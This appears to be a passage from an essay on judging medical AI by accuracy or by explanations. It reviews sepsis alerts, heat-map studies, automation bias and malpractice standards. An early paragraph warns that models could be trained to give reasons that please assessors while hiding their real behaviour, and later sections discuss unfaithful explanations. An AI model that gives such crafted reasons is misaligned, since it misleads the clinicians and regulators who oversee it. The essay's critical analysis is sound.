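One argument for judging medical AI by its performance is that doctors and patients most need to know how well it works. Suppose a study of the sepsis model covered 10,000 ward patients, of whom 200 developed sepsis. If the model raised alerts for 170 of them and for 980 other patients, only 15% of its alerts would be correct. A doctor who knew this would have had a better reason to hesitate before giving two litres of fluid than any heat map could provide. Performance is also measurable, so regulators can use it to compare products. Doctors and regulators accept many drugs on the strength of trials, even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

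Regulators could make matters worse if they required vendors to give reasons for a model's decisions but didn't test those reasons. The easiest way to comply would often be to display an attention map or a paragraph written by the model. Doctors might trust these displays more because a regulator had required them. Developers might also train models to produce reasons that satisfy assessors, which would carry the same risk of hidden behaviour as in Google's accidental experiment.

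Performance figures are averages over the patients, hospitals and habits in the study, so a model can do much worse in some situations than its overall figure suggests. Suppose 600 of the 1,150 alerts came after a doctor had ordered blood cultures, and 150 of these were correct. The other 550 came before any such order, and only 20 were correct. Alerts would then be right 25% of the time when a doctor already suspected infection and less than 4% when nobody did. The overall figure of 15% would not show that the model gave staff very little early warning. If the hospital later began ordering cultures for every patient with a fever, the model's accuracy could fall without any change to its parameters.

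A performance study can reveal this problem without examining the network's internals, but only if someone thinks to divide the alerts by whether a doctor had ordered cultures. An attribution score, an attribution graph or even a written explanation could suggest that division. Comparing the results for the two groups would then test the suggestion on thousands of patients, whether or not the explanation was faithful. Regulators could use explanations this way before approval, at much less risk than accepting them as proof of how the model works.

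Accuracy figures do not explain harm to an individual patient. The family of the man with heart failure would learn little from knowing that 15% of alerts are correct, because they need to know what went wrong with his. A regulator could require vendors of high-risk models to keep replayable records and, when a patient has been hurt, to give investigators supervised access for deletion tests. This would cost more than publishing accuracy figures, and storing complete patient inputs creates privacy risks. Vendors would not have to claim that they understand their networks.

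## How clinicians check a model's advice

In practice, doctors check a model's advice by comparing it with other evidence. They examine the patient, read the chart or the scan, consult a guideline, and, if doubt remains, ask a colleague or order another test. These checks don't require knowing how the model reached its output. A doctor at the bedside can't recompute a score or run a deletion test, and often has only minutes to decide.

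### A sepsis score that doctors ignored

For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed five doctors and a nurse who had used the sepsis module in Epic's record system. The module computes a risk score from the patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

The participants described diagnosis as a series of steps. They form a list of possible causes from the vital signs and an examination, order tests, and revise the list when results arrive. Then they treat, test further or wait. They often have to act on incomplete evidence because a blood culture takes at least eight hours.

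The alerts usually came too late to help. One emergency doctor estimated that staff who relied on them would be three to four hours behind. Two participants said the alerts often went off shortly after they had diagnosed sepsis and ordered tests and antibiotics.

Zhang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 87%, apparently meaning that 87 of every 100 alerts were false. The emergency doctor already had more than 20 interruptions an hour and paid the alerts little attention. Hospital policy still required staff to respond, for instance by recording that treatment had started. A log of these responses would show that someone had dismissed the alert, but not whether anyone had checked the score.

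The module could display how much each factor contributed to a score, but only one of the six participants knew this. Another looked at the score's colour and then followed his usual routine. Most ignored the score because it gave no guidance on what to do next. Zhang and colleagues therefore built SepsisLab, a prototype that shows the uncertainty around a patient's risk and ranks missing blood tests by how much each would reduce that uncertainty. Six clinicians tried it and liked it, but this does not show that it improves diagnosis. The interviews can't show how common these complaints are, because they involved only six people, whom the researchers found through colleagues and referrals.

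Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that clinicians at other hospitals accepted two sepsis warning systems, Sepsis Watch and TREWS, after some initial doubts. They suggest this was partly because developers could test the systems against known diagnoses, the systems helped staff coordinate care, and anyone who distrusted an alert could easily ignore it.

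### Negotiating with treatment advice

Treatment advice is harder to check than a diagnosis, because nobody may ever learn what the best treatment would have been. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making decisions about four real sepsis cases. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model that sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers chose cases in which the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done.

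Each clinician handled one case without AI and three with it. The advice came as text alone, text with a chart of the five variables that most influenced the model's assessment of the patient, or text with a chart of what clinicians had done in similar cases. Compared with text alone, the chart of variables raised clinicians' ratings of the AI's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale and of its effect on their confidence by 1.08 points.

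Clinicians chose the model's treatment about 42% of the time whichever display they saw, compared with 33% when they had not seen the advice. With only 24 decisions per display, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also could not show whether following the advice would have helped the patients.

Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two accepted some part of it every time. The other twelve took some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. One decided to start a vasopressor as recommended, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Another agreed with the drug but would have given fluid first and waited a couple of hours. A decision record with only the options "accepted" and "overridden" would misdescribe both decisions.

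The explanations sometimes made clinicians work harder. One assumed a recommendation was based on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart. But the chart showed a change in blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the clinician spent extra effort guessing what the advice was based on. Clinicians also rated cases as more difficult when they saw what others had done than when they had no AI. Extra thought might prevent a mistake, but it takes time that staff may not have in an emergency.

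### What an alert adds to an examination

Sivaraman and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians wanted to know how developers had designed and validated a tool before they would trust it on individual patients. A hospital can provide some of this information by running the model on its own patients, comparing the alerts with the final diagnoses, and repeating this as patients and practices change.

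Suppose the hospital finds that 15% of its sepsis alerts are correct. A doctor then examines a patient and finds a sign that, among patients with alerts, is four times as common in those with sepsis as in those without. The odds of sepsis become

(0.15 / 0.85) × 4 = 0.71

which is a probability of about 41%. If the sign were only a quarter as common in patients with sepsis, the probability would instead fall to about 4%. One well-chosen observation can therefore change the picture far more than the alert's colour on the screen.

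The calculation also shows why a doctor needs to know what goes into the score. If the model relies heavily on fever, most patients it flags will have a fever, so finding one adds little evidence. Similarly, the doctor who treated the man with heart failure may have counted a colleague's suspicion twice, once from the chart and once through the alert.

### Heat maps and biased models

Interviews show what clinicians want and what they say they do, but not whether explanations improve their accuracy. In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each received written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including the symptoms, examination findings and chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic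 obstructive pulmonary disease (long-term lung damage, often from smoking) was a cause.

Clinicians assessed two of the nine cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six cases came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers deliberately biased. The ninth, The Hospitalist reported, included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to also see heat maps on the X-rays.

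| Advice shown | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of that loss, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the experiment while arguing that transparency can be counterproductive. The results do not support that claim, since accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps than without them. They do show that clinicians could not rely on heat maps to protect them from a bad model.

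According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Clinicians still followed the advice, even though the heat maps showed signs of the fault. Even a faithful explanation is of little use to someone who does not recognise what it reveals. Training might improve the result, since Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants had not known that models could be systematically biased.

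Participants could not examine the patients or order another test, the checks clinicians normally rely on. The harm might therefore be smaller on a real ward, though interruptions and time pressure could make it larger.

Heat maps added little in a study of brain scans too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 MRI scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. SmoothGrad averages gradients over several slightly altered copies of an image. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked in this order, so practice could account for part of either gain.

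The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer, scored better on understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. But the participants were not medical experts, and higher scores on these measures don't show that an explanation improves diagnosis.

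### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

A 2024 experiment in the journal Radiology compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice. In the experiment, 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI system. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. The design was split evenly between local explanations, which drew boxes around the suspicious areas, and global explanations, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis.

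| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |

The boxes helped when the advice was correct, but when it was wrong, the small difference in accuracy was well within chance. Doctors who saw the boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct, which the researchers describe as "reliance without verification". Doctors' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two displays, so they may not notice when an explanation changes how they work.

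One X-ray showed a collapsed right lung. Of the doctors' readings, 153 of 158 were correct when the advice gave that diagnosis, but only 15 of 57 were correct when it suggested pneumonia instead. In both cases the doctors had the X-ray on screen and had looked at it before they saw any advice.

Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the example images by hand. The explanations were designed to be plausible, but they could not be faithful because no model had produced the advice. The boxes still raised accuracy when they accompanied correct advice. Better results after a hospital adds a heat map therefore don't show that the map describes its model. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than advice alone.

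### Attention displays on medical papers

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested attention weights with medical users. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study design, such as randomised trial or systematic review. A Transformer called XLNet suggested a category and its probability. The display marked the words of each abstract according to the attention weights in the model's last layer, averaged over the heads.

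The experts saw the attention weights as background colour, as darker or lighter text, or as a bar under each word, and sometimes saw plain text with no weights. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how much the marked words and the model's probability had helped. For systematic reviews, the marked words averaged 2.58 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. The highest average for the marked words, across all displays and types of article, was about 3. The model's probability always averaged above 4.

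The low ratings for bars are surprising, because people generally judge lengths more precisely than shades of colour. Precision may not matter much to someone scanning an abstract for a useful phrase, and a bar under every word makes a page hard to read.

Carvallo and colleagues also asked the experts to rate their workload, with higher scores meaning more demand or frustration. The experts reported the lowest mental demand with background colour, at 37.2 compared with 46.1 for plain text. They reported the least frustration with plain text, at 27.8 compared with 30.3, and thought they had performed best with it. With five participants and standard deviations mostly between 15 and 30, these differences are weak evidence for any display.

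The study reports no gain in the experts' measured accuracy or speed from any display. The experts' views of their own performance can't replace such measurements, since the doctors who saw boxes on X-rays did not notice how the display affected them. The high ratings for the probability are also ambiguous. XLNet classified articles with an average F1 score of 0.97, so trusting a high probability was usually safe, but it would be dangerous with a model that often gave high probabilities to wrong answers.

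### Why some clinicians follow wrong advice

Automation bias occurs in more than one specialty and affects experienced staff too. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which incorrect AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions on mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. McCradden and Stedman (2024), in *Explaining decisions without explainability?*, describe research on skin cancer in which clinicians at several levels of experience did worse with incorrect AI output than with none.

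In a study of antidepressant choices, which McCradden and Stedman also cite, wrong recommendations did the most damage when they came with a list of the patient features that had supposedly led to them. Such a list gives doctors reasons they can repeat, and a true fact about the patient can make poor advice sound well founded. In another study, some clinicians accepted every incorrect recommendation and others rejected them all, so an average would hide the difference between two groups who need opposite kinds of training.

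Explanations can raise both clinicians' accuracy and their reliance on a model. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) reports on a working group convened by the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator. In the group's pilot study, explanations of individual predictions generally increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians also relied too much on the AI's suggestions. The group recommends training and continued use of explanations. A hospital that follows this advice should measure results separately for correct and incorrect outputs, because a good average could come entirely from the cases where the model was right.

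### Can an explanation justify one decision?

In a 2021 article in The Lancet Digital Health, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods give false assurance about individual decisions. According to the summary of their argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour, but users often have no sound way to judge whether the explanation of a single case makes sense. Ghassemi and colleagues put more weight on thorough validation, including tests on patients from outside the development data.

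Heat maps show which parts of an image a model was sensitive to, but not what it detected there. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* calls this problem the interpretability gap. A dermatologist who sees an irregular border in the highlighted part of a mole will probably assume that the border led to the model's diagnosis. Looking harder for a medical reason can make the problem worse, because dermatologists are good at finding one.

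The philosopher Alex John London similarly argues for judging AI by its accuracy, using the familiar comparison with drugs. *“Just” accuracy?* (2022) summarises his view that opaque decisions based on observed associations are already common in medicine. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) also argues that clinicians care more about using information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how that source produced it.

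Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines, partly because the operator has to recognise how the machine can fail. The drug comparison is also weak because a model's accuracy can drift, whereas a tablet's ingredients stay the same from one hospital to the next. Past trials are still the best evidence of whether a model works, but they need repeating more often than drug trials.

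### Detecting errors, contesting decisions and learning

Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can be unreliable and that none can replace a clinical trial. But they object to treating explanations and trials as alternatives, since a hospital can require both. Trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients, and can become outdated quickly. An explanation might reveal that a model is clinically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial. This argument is strong when applied to developers, who have the time and access to test what an explanation suggests.

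Cinà and colleagues distinguish images from health records for use at the bedside. A clinician can judge whether a glucose level is a sensible reason for a prediction, but can't do the same for a single pixel, which has no medical meaning by itself. The intensive-care clinician who noticed that the model's chart left out central venous pressure made this kind of check. But a readable explanation can still be unfaithful, as the display in the sepsis dispute was.

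*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) argues that explanations help resolve disagreements between clinicians and AI, mainly when the error is systematic. Random errors are harder to spot, especially when the clinician agrees with them. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues challenges this view, because the models' bias was systematic and the heat maps still gave little protection. A specialist reviewing 200 heat maps together might still notice the same irrelevant area in each, but that kind of review is part of monitoring a model rather than making a decision about one patient.

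Patients may want explanations even when a model is accurate. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of public attitudes to AI decisions in several areas, found that people valued explanations for exposing errors, such as incorrect data behind a poor credit score, and for preparing an appeal. If an emergency department gave a patient low priority because her record wrongly listed her chest pain as an old complaint, she could correct the entry only if somebody told her it had affected the decision. An unfaithful explanation would lead her to dispute the wrong entry.

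*"Just" accuracy?* argues that fair procedures require explanations when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of the ethical arguments, reports a more flexible position in which the need for explanation grows with the consequences of the decision. Some of the papers it covers would accept an opaque system where patients have no good alternative, such as in a region with few specialists. Accepting an opaque system seems reasonable when patients can decline its advice, but less so when it decides who gets the last intensive-care bed.

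Doctors might also learn from a model that has found a pattern they had missed. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) lists discovery as one reason to seek explanations, for example in drug development or trial design, but says that the benefits still need to be proven in practice. Shmatko et al. and Cinà et al. both caution against inferring causes of disease from a model's behaviour. A surprising explanation can suggest new research, but it should not change treatment before that research is done.

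People may also learn something false about the model itself. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* covers an argument by Babic and colleagues that explanations added after the fact produce "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. Deletion tests reduce this risk, but none of the clinicians in these studies could run one.

### What makes a decision defensible

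McCradden and Stedman argue that explanations of individual predictions are not enough for a good clinical decision and may not be necessary. In a malpractice case, a court compares what a doctor did with what a doctor in a similar position with similar resources would have done. A decision can be reasonable even if the patient comes to harm. It should rest on all the evidence available at the time, of which a model's output is only one part.

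A model that predicts whether patients can safely go home might give the same prediction for two patients in different circumstances. One lives near the hospital and has good insurance, while the other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care. A wrong prediction is more dangerous for the second patient, who may not come back in time. A doctor who knows about these circumstances should take them into account, but even a perfect explanation of the model's output would not include them if the model never received that information.

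McCradden and Stedman also describe a doctor who enters a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT to look for possible diagnoses. This may be a reasonable way to widen the search, but accepting the answer as the diagnosis would be like trusting a random search result. They suggest asking whether the decision would still seem reasonable without the chatbot. They also tell clinicians to write down their own reasons, since courts have not yet settled the standard of care for particular AI tools.

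The doctor who gave two litres of fluid to a man with heart failure would therefore have to justify more than relying on a score of 0.80. A court might ask whether the doctor listened to the man's lungs, considered a smaller dose, checked him again after the first half-litre, or called a senior colleague. Saying that the screen highlighted his temperature would be a weak defence, even if the temperature did raise the score.

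This argument covers only the clinician's conduct, so the model still needs to be investigated. If the family also blamed the hospital or the vendor, the cause of the alert could matter a great deal, and the doctor's notes could not show what it was. The misleading display could also matter to the doctor's defence, because a court would have to judge the decision by what the doctor could reasonably have known at 02:14.
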